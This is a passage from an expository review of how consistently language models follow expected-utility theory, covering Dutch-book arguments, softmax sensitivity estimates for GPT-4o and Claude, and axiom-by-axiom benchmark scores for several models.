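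Rabinowicz describes the exploiter in these arguments as knowing no more than the agent does. Without that condition, a loss may show only that the exploiter was better informed, as when a dealer who knows tomorrow's prices takes money from a consistent customer. Language models often can't meet the condition. A model that answers each user in a separate conversation has no record of the bets it has accepted elsewhere and no information about what offers will come next. A Dutch book against it still shows that its answers conflict, but the cause may be that the system gives it no memory, rather than how it chooses.

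With most forecasts, there is no one to exploit an inconsistency. Nobody could trade on the probabilities in the stock-return experiment, and Andrews and Sarkar describe their "profits" as a measure of incoherence rather than a financial return. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) questions whether we can judge an agent's beliefs and preferences by the bad choices they could lead to. A loss on one set of bets would be enough to fault those beliefs and preferences only if they brought no advantage elsewhere.

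Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, applies these doubts to the prediction that advanced AI will behave as if it maximises expected utility. The prediction rests on an argument, going back to Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is open to exploitation. It also assumes that developers will put great effort into making advanced AI competent, and that competent systems won't let others exploit them.

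Bales rejects the first step because it fails for continuity, one of the four axioms. Suppose an agent will never accept any risk of a disaster. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk, and also to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be a poor use of a penny, but the agent lowers its risk each time it pays, so it never faces a guaranteed loss. Elliott Thornley has argued that the first step also fails for completeness.

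Bales also does not expect competent systems to avoid every possible exploitation, because the protection is worth less than it seems. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to offer. Such a person could often use fraud, threats or better information instead, which consistent preferences do not protect against. Company boards face intense competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even when every member's preferences are transitive. If cycles were ruinous in practice, we might expect boards to have found another method.

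Consistency also has drawbacks. Developers could put the effort of removing every cycle into teaching the system about finance, which might protect its money better. Choosing exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would is computationally intractable when an agent has to distinguish very many possible situations. An AI system with circular preferences might also avoid building a consistent successor, since the successor would have to lack at least one of those preferences and might use resources to act against it.

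These points are strong objections to the claim that advanced AI will be perfectly consistent, but they are compatible with a weaker claim. Bales accepts that competition and training may push AI systems towards expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations they meet often and where somebody could exploit them. An AI agent that trades in prediction markets all day would be under pressure to keep its prices consistent. The same agent might have inconsistent preferences about pizza toppings indefinitely, because it never has to choose any.

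## How closely choices follow expected utility

An agent's choices can conflict because its preferences are inconsistent, or because it has consistent preferences and sometimes fails to act on them. Efficiency indices and sure losses don't distinguish these cases, because they take the agent's choices or stated probabilities as given. Helzner finds pass-or-fail verdicts too blunt and models how the agent makes its choices. In this model, the agent has probabilities and utilities, but its choices are partly random. A single number, its sensitivity or alpha ($\alpha$), describes how strongly expected utility influences them.

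### The softmax rule

Suppose the odds that an agent picks one option over another depend only on the difference between their expected utilities, whatever else is on the menu. Let $g(d)$ be the odds in favour of an option whose expected utility is higher by $d$. If A is better than B by $x$, and B is better than C by $y$, the odds of A over C are the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C, so

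$$g(x + y) = g(x)\,g(y).$$

The only continuous functions with this property are exponentials, $g(d) = e^{\alpha d}$. Converting the odds into probabilities gives the softmax rule,

$$P(r) = \frac{e^{\alpha\, EU(r)}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha\, EU(j)}},$$

where the sum covers every option on the menu and $\alpha$ is at least 0. The formula for a language model's next token has the same form, with the token's score in place of expected utility and $1/\tau$ in place of $\alpha$. But the sampling temperature $\tau$ is a setting that somebody chooses, whereas a tester has to estimate alpha from the agent's choices.

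For example, an agent might choose between two options with expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5. At an alpha of 5, the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) of picking the better option is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the agent picks it about 62% of the time. At an alpha of 20, the log-odds are 2, and the agent picks it about 88% of the time. The table also covers a menu with a third option worth nothing.

| Alpha | Menu of 0.6 and 0.5 | Menu of 0.6, 0.5 and 0 |
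|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 5 | 62%, 38% | 60%, 37%, 3% |
| 20 | 88%, 12% | 88%, 12%, under 0.01% |
| 50 | 99.3%, 0.7% | 99.3%, 0.7%, practically 0% |

At an alpha of 0, the agent is equally likely to pick any option, whatever its expected utility. As alpha rises, the odds between any two options shift towards the one with higher expected utility. As alpha approaches infinity, the agent always picks the best option, or chooses evenly among the best if several tie.

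The probability of choosing a middling option can rise before it falls. In the three-option menu, the probability of choosing the option worth 0.5 rises from 33% to 37%, because at first the option gains more from the worst option than it loses to the best. An option gains probability as long as its expected utility is above the average expected utility of the agent's current choices. Helzner's *Abstract Formulation of the SEU Sensitivity Model* (2026) stated that every inferior option loses probability throughout, but Helzner later corrected this.

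The softmax rule also implies that most errors occur between options with similar expected utilities. At an alpha of 20, an agent picks an option that is 0.1 worse about 12% of the time, but one that is 0.5 worse less than once in 20,000 choices. Real agents may not follow this pattern. Suppose an agent makes 300 choices between options 0.5 apart and gets one wrong because it misread the prompt. The alpha that best fits this record is 11.4, which predicts that the agent will get 24% of choices between options 0.1 apart wrong, though it might get nearly all of them right.

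### Stretching the utility scale

Alpha affects choices only through its product with the gap in expected utility. If we measure utility from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, the gap between 0.6 and 0.5 becomes 10, and alpha has to fall from 20 to 0.2 to produce the same 88%. Helzner's convention of setting the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 fixes the scale. Alpha is then the log-odds that the agent would choose the best outcome over the worst when both are certain.

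This convention makes alpha comparable only between tasks with the same best and worst outcomes. Suppose a purchasing agent values every dollar equally and picks an option worth one dollar more 73% of the time (log-odds of 1). If a task's outcomes range from 0 to 10 dollars, one dollar is 0.1 of the scale and alpha is 10. If they range from 0 to 1,000 dollars, one dollar is 0.001 of the scale and the same behaviour gives an alpha of 1,000. An agent with an alpha of 10 in both tasks would need a difference of 100 dollars in the larger task to choose as reliably as it does with a difference of one dollar in the smaller task.

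Adding a single extreme outcome has the same effect. If a small risk of deleting a company's database is added to a coding agent's task, the differences between ordinary outcomes shrink to a tiny fraction of the scale. The agent's alpha then has to rise for its choices between ordinary outcomes to stay the same.

### Cautious agents that seem to take more risks

Economists studying attitudes to risk had already found a problem with parameters like alpha. If two options have the same average payoff, we expect a more risk-averse agent to be more likely to pick the safer one. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, pointed out that models with such parameters don't guarantee this.

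Wilcox discusses an experiment with prizes of 0, 50, 100 and 150 pounds. Suppose two agents, both with an alpha of 50, choose between 100 pounds for certain and a coin flip between 50 and 150. The bolder agent's utility for $x$ pounds is $(x/150)^{0.5}$ and the more cautious agent's is $(x/150)^{0.1}$, so both functions run from 0 to 1 as the convention requires.

| | Bolder agent | More cautious agent |
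|---|---|---|
| Utility of 50 pounds | 0.5774 | 0.8960 |
| Utility of 100 pounds | 0.8165 | 0.9603 |
| Expected utility of the coin flip | 0.7887 | 0.9480 |
| Advantage of the certain 100 pounds | 0.0278 | 0.0123 |
| Chance of picking the coin flip | 20% | 35% |

The more cautious agent gambles more often because the two options differ little on its utility scale. It values getting at least 50 pounds so highly that all amounts above 50 fall within the top tenth of that scale.

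Wilcox's remedy, called contextual utility, divides the gap by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes in that choice. The gap in favour of the certain payment becomes 0.066 for the bolder agent and 0.118 for the more cautious one. If the bolder agent still picks the coin flip 20% of the time, the more cautious agent now picks it 8% of the time. Wilcox found this model explained the choices in a well-known experiment better than models without the adjustment, and that its advantage was largest when predicting new choices.

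Apesteguia and Ballester (2014), in *Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion*, proved that the problem is general. Whenever one expected-utility agent is strictly more risk-averse than another and the same random error is added to their utilities, there is some gamble and some certain payment for which the more risk-averse agent is more likely than the other to gamble.

In one example, an agent can take 2 for certain or a gamble with a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of 21. A risk-neutral agent takes the gamble 88% of the time. As risk aversion increases, this falls to about a third, then rises back towards a half, because an extremely cautious agent's utilities for all these outcomes are nearly the same. So an agent that gambles 40% of the time could be moderately or extremely cautious. Fixing the utilities of the worst and best outcomes at 0 and 1 would remove this ambiguity here,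 because the gamble contains both outcomes, but not in the choice between 100 pounds and the coin flip.

Apesteguia and Ballester prefer a model in which the randomness affects the agent's risk aversion rather than the utility of each option. A more risk-averse agent is then never more likely to take the riskier option. They also point out that contextual utility guarantees this only for certain comparisons involving three outcomes.

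The objection matters for measuring departures because it shows that equal alphas don't mean equal error rates. In the table, the more cautious agent picks the option it likes less 35% of the time, and the bolder one does so 20% of the time. One could argue that the objection's standard is too strict, since both agents prefer the certain payment and a more risk-averse agent need not act on that preference more reliably.

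Helzner responds by comparing alphas only within a study in which every problem draws on the same outcomes, so the range of utilities stays the same. This answers Wilcox's objection when any option could lead to the best or the worst outcome. It doesn't support comparisons between studies with different outcomes, and Helzner doesn't claim that it does.

### Why beliefs and utilities are harder to recover

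When choices depend on the agent's own probabilities, a tester has to estimate alpha, the agent's beliefs and its utilities. The choices provide much more information about alpha than about the other two.

Suppose an agent is deciding which insurance claim to send to two fraud investigators. The worst outcome, with a utility of 0, is that neither investigator thinks the claim worth pursuing. The best, with a utility of 1, is that both do. If the agent gives a split verdict a utility of 0.5, and expects a split with probability 0.4 and agreement to pursue with probability 0.4, the claim's expected utility is 0.6. The expected utility is also 0.6 if the agent gives a split verdict a utility of 0.8, and expects a split with probability 0.5 and agreement to pursue with probability 0.2. As with the agent that carries an umbrella, we can't tell from the agent's choices which description is right.

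Alpha has a similar problem in principle, since an alpha of 20 with an expected-utility gap of 0.1 produces the same choices as an alpha of 10 with a gap of 0.2. Helzner's estimates avoid this by combining the choices with prior assumptions about how widely expected utilities probably vary. Helzner tested the estimates on 50 simulated agents with known alphas. The 90% intervals contained the true alpha for 45 of them, but the intervals for beliefs and utilities stayed wide.

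These simulated agents had beliefs drawn from the distribution that the estimation assumed, so the test doesn't show that the method would recover alpha for an agent with much more extreme beliefs.

In further simulations, Helzner replaced half of an agent's 50 choices with choices between lotteries with stated probabilities. The intervals for utilities became only 0.8% narrower, and alpha was no easier to estimate, although in theory such choices should help because only the utilities are unknown. Doubling the number of ordinary choices from 25 to 50 reduced the typical error in alpha by 27%, so a tester who cares mainly about alpha is better off collecting more choices of whatever kind is easiest to collect.

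### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Helzner's July 2026 study applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded. In the insurance task, the model played a claims analyst who had to choose one claim from a menu of two to four to send to the fraud investigators. *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed, and Why It Did Not Travel* (Helzner, 2026) describes a menu of four claims: an emergency-room visit, a burst pipe with photos that didn't match the story, a $60,000 theft with no forced entry and broken cameras, and hail damage that weather records confirmed. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4o picked the theft in all three orders of presentation.

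The other task used gambles on urns, with payouts from 0 to 3 dollars. Some urns had known contents and others had partly or largely unknown contents, as in thought experiments Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961.

Each task had 30 claims or gambles. The language model first wrote an assessment of each one, then chose between the assessments. Helzner presented 100 menus in three orders each, for about 300 choices at each of five sampling temperatures. The temperatures ran from 0 to 1.5 for GPT-4o and from 0 to 1 for Claude, the highest setting its provider allows. The slope in the table is the change in alpha for each one-point rise in temperature.

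| Model and task | Alpha, from lowest to highest temperature | Slope | 90% interval for the slope | Probability of a decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | 74, 55, 56, 39, 36 | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | 110, 107, 100, 84, 52 | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude, insurance | 71, 53, 73, 71, 55 | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude, urns | 85, 56, 82, 53, 66 | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

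GPT-4o's alpha fell as the temperature rose in both tasks. On the insurance task it roughly halved, from 74 to 36. For two claims 0.03 apart in expected utility, that drop reduces the chance of picking the better one from 90% to 75%. For claims 0.1 apart, the chance stays above 97%.

The decline is smaller than we would expect if temperature affected only the final answer. If the token scores stayed fixed, raising the temperature fivefold should divide alpha by five. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.5, GPT-4o's alpha fell by only about a third on the insurance task and about half on the urn task. Sampling also cannot explain why alpha is finite at a temperature of 0, where a language model's answers are almost deterministic. Some of the apparent randomness must come from elsewhere, such as the order of the options or a poor match between the fitted utilities and whatever GPT-4o was responding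 to. Temperature also affected the written assessments, so alpha describes the whole two-stage process rather than the final choice alone.

The Claude results are inconclusive. Helzner calculated that, on the insurance task, the study could reliably detect a decline in alpha with temperature only if the slope was steeper than about −36 (three methods gave magnitudes of 34.7, 36.0 and 36.3). Claude's alpha averaged 67.5 on this task, so raising the temperature from 0 to 1 would have had to cut it by about half for the study to detect the change reliably. A slope of −24.6, the same as GPT-4o's, would have been too shallow. If the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of choices, reliably detecting a slope of that size would take a little over twice as many choices.

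The data don't establish that the two language models respond differently to temperature. In Helzner's *2×2 Factorial Synthesis* (2026), the probability that GPT-4o's slope was steeper than Claude's on the insurance task was 0.82. Excluding GPT-4o's results at 1.5, a temperature at which Claude wasn't tested, didn't change that probability. The evidence from the urns is weaker, because the probability that GPT-4o's alpha declined fell from 0.98 to 0.77 after the same exclusion, matching the probability for Claude. The synthesis concludes that the difference in temperature ranges doesn't explain the contrast between the models, but it may explain most of the contrast on the urns.

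The study was also exploratory. Helzner first tested GPT-4o on insurance and Claude on urns, and added the other two combinations after the results disagreed. He used the same 30 claims or gambles at every temperature, so the pattern might not hold for a different set.

We can't tell from the table whether GPT-4o was more sensitive to expected utility with urns than with claims, even though its alpha at a temperature of 0 was higher for urns (110) than for claims (74). Under the fitted model's prior, the typical gap in expected utility between the best and worst options on a menu was about 0.11 for urns and 0.19 for claims. Multiplying each alpha by its gap gives log-odds of about 12 for urns and 14 for claims, which reverses the order.

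### Telling the model to maximise expected utility

An obvious way to raise alpha is to tell the agent to maximise expected utility. Helzner's *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026) repeated the GPT-4o insurance experiment with an extra prompt paragraph telling the model to consider its probability and utility for each outcome and pick the claim with the highest probability-weighted utility. The menus and the written assessments stayed the same.

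| Temperature | Alpha with the original prompt | Alpha with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1 | 57.0 |
| 0.3 | 54.9 | 52.8 |
| 0.7 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| 1.0 | 39.1 | 43.3 |
| 1.5 | 36.0 | 26.3 |

Alpha was lower with the instruction at four of the five temperatures. The average difference was 5.3, with a 90% interval from −8.7 to 21.2, so the instruction may have had no effect. Helzner had expected it to raise alpha, and suggests it might have disrupted a judgement GPT-4o already made well, or prompted a calculation it did badly. The prompt also told GPT-4o to reply with only the number of the claim, so it could not write out any calculation. A model that reasons before answering might respond differently to the instruction.

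### Biases that look like beliefs or noise

Helzner interprets alpha through Isaac Levi's distinction between commitment and performance. People who accept the laws of arithmetic still make mistakes in sums, and an agent committed to maximising expected utility may likewise fail to do so. On this reading, a low alpha means poor performance. But the estimate assumes that the agent has this commitment, and an agent that follows some other principle can receive a high or low alpha.

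Suppose one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. An agent that dislikes unknown odds would rather bet on the first urn, whether the bet is on red or on black. No expected-utility maximiser strictly prefers the first urn for both bets, because the probabilities of red and black in the second urn must add up to 1 and so can't both be below a half.

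Helzner's method can nevertheless give this agent a high alpha. It estimates beliefs separately for each gamble, so the beliefs about two bets on the same urn don't have to be consistent. It can assign a 40% chance of winning to the bet on red from the second urn and 40% to the bet on black. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, the expected utility of betting on the first urn is then 0.1 higher each time, and an agent with an alpha of 100 would almost always pick it. The agent's systematic dislike of unknown odds then appears in the estimate as two inconsistent beliefs that it acts on very reliably. Helzner therefore draws no conclusions about attitudes to ambiguity from the urn task.

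The same flexibility limits what the insurance results can show. With 32 numbers describing each of only 30 claims, the fitted beliefs can give the claims almost any pattern of expected utilities, although the prior assumptions make extreme patterns less likely. A high alpha is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o followed a stable ranking of the claims, but much weaker evidence that it produced this ranking by weighing outcomes by their probabilities. An analyst who ranked claims only by the amount of money at stake could score just as well.

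Other biases don't correspond to any beliefs, so they count as noise. An agent that always picks the first option on the page is perfectly predictable, but when the tester shuffles the options, its choices look random and its alpha will be close to 0.

The Allais choices show that there is more than one way to explain away a single departure. Suppose an agent always picks the certain million from the first menu and the 10% chance of 5 million from the second. Set the utility of 5 million to 1 and that of 1 million to $v$. In both menus, the expected utility of the option more likely to win a prize, minus that of the other option, is $0.11v - 0.10$, so the softmax rule requires the agent to pick the likelier prize with the same probability each time. Since the agent always picks it in the first menu and never in the second, the closest the rule can come to matching these choices is a probability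 of 50% in both.

The fitted model can reach 50% with alpha at 0, which means the agent chooses at random. It can also reach 50% with $v$ at 10/11, which makes the agent exactly indifferent in both menus, so alpha can be as high as the agent's other choices suggest. Neither setting describes an agent that makes the same two choices every time.

Checks of how well the model fits can miss such problems. Helzner compared the real choices with choices simulated from the fitted model and found no sign of systematic misfit in any of the 20 conditions. But a model that can represent a bias as odd beliefs will fit the biased choices well. To detect a dislike of unknown odds, a tester could include bets on both colours from the same urn and require the two colours' probabilities to add up to 1. The model could then no longer represent the bias as a pair of odd beliefs. The bias would lower alpha instead,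 unless the model also included a separate parameter for the agent's attitude to ambiguity.

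## Scoring each axiom separately

An agent can have a low alpha because it chooses almost at random, or because it always picks the first option listed. These faults need different remedies, but alpha alone doesn't distinguish them. A tester can instead write separate questions for each axiom and report a score for each. Buchanan and Foster did this for twelve language models in 2026, using six conditions.

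### Reading utilities from next-token scores

Each menu offered two investment portfolios, one labelled A and the other B, with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary). For example, one portfolio might return 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The model had to answer with a single token and no reasoning. Buchanan and Foster treat the model's score for each label, $z_i$, as a rescaled utility:

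$$z_i = \kappa V_i + c.$$

Here $V_i$ is the utility of the portfolio with label $i$, and $c$ stands for anything in the prompt that raises or lowers all the scores equally. It cancels when we compare two options:

$$z_A - z_B = \kappa\,(V_A - V_B).$$

$V$ is in percentage points of expected return, minus a penalty for risk, so $\kappa$ is roughly the number of points the score gains for each additional percentage point. At a sampling temperature of 1, $\kappa$ plays the same role as alpha, on a different utility scale.

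Seven of the models were open. For the five closed ones, Buchanan and Foster mostly had to ask each question 20 to 50 times.

A model may also favour a position on the page, so they presented each menu twice, with the portfolios swapped, and took half the difference between the two A-minus-B gaps. Suppose a model would score one portfolio 2 points higher than the other if position had no effect, and being listed first adds 1 point. The gap is 3 when the better portfolio is listed first, as A, and −1 when it is listed second, as B. Half the difference is $\tfrac12(3-(-1)) = 2$, which is the gap without the position effect.

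### Six conditions and their scores

Three of the scores vary continuously between 0 and 1. Completeness is the probability that the model gives a valid answer, $P(A) + P(B)$. Label invariance, which Buchanan and Foster call reflexivity, uses menus that offer the same portfolio under both labels. The model should then pick each label equally often, and its score is

$$R = 1 - \frac{|P(A) - P(B)|}{P(A) + P(B)} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{|z_A - z_B|/\tau}},$$

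where $\tau$ is the sampling temperature.

For the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the researchers added a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either of the others. If $D$ is the resulting change in the log-odds of choosing A over B, the score is

$$I = \frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}}.$$

Despite its name, this condition is different from the independence axiom. An expected-utility maximiser won't change its ranking of A and B when an inferior option is added, but only the softmax rule requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay exactly the same. An agent can therefore have a low score and a stable ranking.

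The other three scores are the share of items that the model passes.

- **Monotonicity.** When one portfolio has a higher expected return and less risk, the model must give it the higher probability. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that an expected-utility maximiser who enjoys risk could fail this.
- **Transitivity.** The model's favourites among three portfolios, compared in pairs, must not form a circle. This is weak stochastic transitivity, which the older Llama models tested by Song and colleagues also rarely violated.
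- **Continuity.** The researchers take three portfolios that the model ranks from best to worst and move in steps from the worst to the best, comparing each step with the middle one. The model passes if its preference changes sides somewhere along the way.

None of the six conditions is the von Neumann-Morgenstern independence axiom, so a model could score 1 on all of them without maximising expected utility.

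### Results for twelve models

All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The table gives the other scores, with the fitted $\kappa$.

| Model | Completeness | Label invariance | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.48 |
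| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.16 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.39 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.38 |
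| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.04 |

The perfect monotonicity score is more impressive than the perfect continuity score. A model that chose at random would fail about half the monotonicity items, so passing all of them is good evidence that the models respond to the numbers. The continuity test compares eight points on each path with the middle portfolio, and a path passes if the model's preference changes sides somewhere along it. Random preferences would pass on 127 paths out of 128, on average. A sudden jump from strongly favouring one portfolio to strongly favouring the other would also pass.

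Transitivity is high for every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku. The paper's text gives the lowest score as 0.957, but its table lists 0.857 for Haiku. Haiku's probabilities are estimates from 25 answers per comparison, so some of its cycles may come from sampling error between nearly tied portfolios.

Label invariance is below 0.1 for nine of the twelve models. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because an investor gets the same portfolio under either label. But position also affected choices between different portfolios, so the bias can change which portfolio an investor gets. Buchanan and Foster checked how often the seven open models picked the same position after the portfolios swapped places. The models never did so in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk. They did so in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with more risk, and in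 42% where the two portfolios had about the same estimated utility.

Label invariance also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. With the standard wording, Gemma 2 scored 0.797 and Ministral 0.088. When a compact list replaced the full sentences, Gemma 2 fell to 0.487 and Ministral rose to 0.725. Their scores for irrelevant alternatives barely changed.

### How temperature and scale change the scores

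Suppose a model's score for "A" is always one point higher than its score for "B" when both labels describe the same portfolio.

| Sampling temperature | Chance of A | Chance of B | Label invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.0001 |

The model's bias is the same in every row. Lowering the temperature makes the model act on that bias more consistently, which pushes the label invariance score towards 0. The score for irrelevant alternatives also falls if the added option shifts the odds. Monotonicity, transitivity and continuity don't change, because they depend only on which option has the higher score. A tester who sets the temperature near 0 to reduce random variation will therefore make some parts of the profile look much worse. Buchanan and Foster kept the temperature at 1 throughout.

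A higher $\kappa$ has the same effect as a lower temperature. Among the seven open models, the score for irrelevant alternatives falls almost steadily as $\kappa$ rises. We can correct for this by converting each average score back into a change in log-odds and dividing by $\kappa$. After this correction, the added portfolio shifts Llama 3.1 8B's comparison by the equivalent of about 4.2 percentage points of expected return, and Gemma 4's by about 1.8. Gemma 4 has the lowest score of all twelve models but the smallest shift of the seven open ones. The conversion is approximate because each score is an average over many menus, but it suggests that Gemma 4's low score mostly reflects how strongly it responds to everything.

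An experiment with retrained models supports part of this explanation. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen utility function at $\kappa$ values of 1, 2 and 4, and its scores for irrelevant alternatives were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50. If the added option had shifted utilities by the same amount each time, the last two scores would have been about 0.90 and 0.80. The rest of the decline seems to come from a real increase in sensitivity to the added option.

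### Pass rates for the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

Tak and colleagues score the four axioms behind expected utility, including independence.

| Axiom | What the model compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The same two options in both orders | Share of questions where it picks the same option both times |
| Transitivity | Every pair from a set of three options | Share of sets with no circle |
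| Continuity | A sure 20 dollars and a lottery, at 21 probabilities | Lower if it switches more than once |
| Independence | Two lotteries, then mixtures of each with a third | Share of cases where its ranking stays the same |

An independence item might begin with a choice between 30 dollars and 20 dollars. The next question replaces each payment with a 67% chance of receiving it and a 33% chance of receiving 10 dollars, and the model should still prefer the option that includes 30 dollars. The model always gives its highest-scoring answer, so pass rates on these items don't reflect how strong its preferences are.

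Models that reasoned in writing before answering complied more with the axioms. Reasoning also helped in a gambling task that didn't tell the model to maximise its money. A model's chance of taking the gamble rose steeply around the point where the gamble's expected value equalled the sure payment, whereas without reasoning it often barely changed as the expected value rose. Steering models towards emotions such as fear or anger lowered their overall compliance.

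Other experiments found that reasoning helps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that chose almost perfectly rationally when they reasoned step by step, but otherwise chose noisily and sometimes ignored probabilities. In *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, four models often chose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. The average rate of these conflicts was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest.

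By contrast, Buchanan and Foster found that position bias grew in all four ordinary models they asked to explain their reasoning first. Dividing by $\kappa$ again expresses the bias in percentage points of expected return. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth about 4.5 points without reasoning and 14.4 with it. For Qwen 3 8B, a bias of 1.0 point towards the first option became a bias of 1.9 points towards the second. The results may differ because Tak and colleagues mainly tested models trained to reason, whereas Buchanan and Foster only changed the prompt. Whether reasoning improves rationality therefore depends on the kind of reasoning and on the axiom.

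Even with reasoning, a model can have inconsistencies that none of the four scores covers. Tak and colleagues asked the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B for the lowest price at which it would sell small goods, such as a mug, and the highest price it would pay for them. Its selling price averaged $5.17 and its buying price $7.89. A trader could buy an item from the model and sell it back at these prices for an average profit of $2.72.

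### Report cards with adjustable weights

Combining a profile into one score requires deciding how much each part counts. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) leaves this decision to the user. It divides economic rationality into 64 elements, ranging from arithmetic and transitivity to game theory and auctions, and provides multiple-choice questions for 49 of them. The questions cover subjects such as finance and medicine at several difficulty levels. To make a report card, the user picks the elements, subjects, difficulty levels and scoring metric that suit the intended use. Someone who wants a model to stand in for human subjects can even reward it for showing human biases, so the same answers could score very differently for different users.

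The results are now mainly of historical interest. The best of the 14 models, GPT-4 Turbo, answered 63.6% of questions correctly, closing about a third of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. It closed about three quarters of the gap on the easiest questions but did no better than guessing on questions from grade 9 upwards. Its performance also varied widely between elements. On the element that tests for the certainty effect, the tendency to give too much weight to sure gains that the Allais choices illustrate, it closed only 8% of the gap, but 51% when it explained its reasoning.

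Every question in STEER has a right answer, so it measures correctness rather than consistency. The element on maximising expected utility assumes that utility rises linearly with the payoff, so a perfectly consistent agent that dislikes risk would lose marks.

*STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 58 elements of microeconomics, such as choosing what to buy on a budget or how much to produce at given prices. Raman, Lundy and colleagues argue that a single metric can give a skewed picture of a model's abilities, so they report several. They tested 27 models, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, achieved top performance on every element. The weights therefore don't affect which model comes first, but they can affect how the others rank, because most of those had different strengths.

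### Locating faults and adding up scores

A profile helps a developer choose a remedy. GPT-4o scores perfectly on transitivity but almost 0 on label invariance, so showing it each menu in both orders and combining the answers should remove much of the problem. Claude 4.5 Haiku's preference cycles remained after Buchanan and Foster made that correction, so the cycles need another explanation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* suggests using violations the way psychologists do, as clues to how a system makes decisions.

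Profiles also show when fixing one fault worsens another. Buchanan and Foster first trained Llama 3.1 8B only to match a cautious utility function, then trained another version with added penalties for inconsistency. The penalties raised the score for irrelevant alternatives from 0.587 to 0.800, but transitivity fell from 0.999 to 0.958, with cycles in five of 120 sets of three portfolios. An equally weighted average of the six scores hides this decline because it rises from 0.930 to 0.956. The average would fall if transitivity counted five times as much as each of the other conditions, and an investor who worries about money pumps might prefer that weighting.

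Without weights, we can say that one model is better than another only if it scores at least as high on every condition. This holds for 10 of the 66 pairs of models in Buchanan and Foster's results. With equal weights, the small Llama 3.1 8B comes first with an average of 0.942, while GPT-4o gets 0.718. If only monotonicity, continuity and transitivity count, GPT-4o is slightly ahead. Llama's lead with equal weights is also partly due to its very small $\kappa$, because a model that gave every option the same probability would score perfectly on label invariance and irrelevant alternatives, although it would fail every monotonicity item.

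Weights are hard to interpret when conditions overlap, because one fault can lower several scores. Suppose a model always picks the first option. Tak and colleagues would give it 0 for completeness. Their sample questions for transitivity list the lie before the truth, silence before the truth, and the lie before silence, so the model's answers would form a consistent ranking and pass. If the questions instead listed the lie before the truth, the truth before silence, and silence before the lie, its answers would form a cycle, and it would lose marks on both axioms for the same fault.

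Buchanan and Foster suggest that a similar overlap explains why their two weakest scores "covary strongly", since a model sensitive to position may also be sensitive to an extra option. But the correlation across the twelve models in their table is only 0.24. Gemma 2 does well on label invariance and badly on irrelevant alternatives, and Gemini does the opposite. For these models, the two scores seem to measure largely different things.

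Raman and colleagues handle overlap with a graph showing which elements depend on which others. Maximising utility, for instance, depends on transitivity. Their measure of dependency robustness adds up how far a model's score on an advanced element exceeds its scores on the simpler elements behind it. If a model scores 0.6 on the advanced element and 0.4 and 0.7 on two simpler ones, the result is 0.2, because the 0.7 adds nothing. A high value suggests that the model may have found the right answer without the skills the question was meant to test. It can also result from a fault in the test. Models did better at finding certain equilibria in games than at a simpler skill that this should require, and Raman and colleagues concluded that their equilibrium questions didn't represent the harder games well enough.

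Scoring axioms separately can also miss conflicts that involve more than one axiom. Suppose an agent makes these three choices:

| Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|
| 20 dollars for certain | 50% chance of 30 dollars, otherwise 10 |
| 25% chance of 30 dollars, otherwise 10 | 15 dollars for certain |
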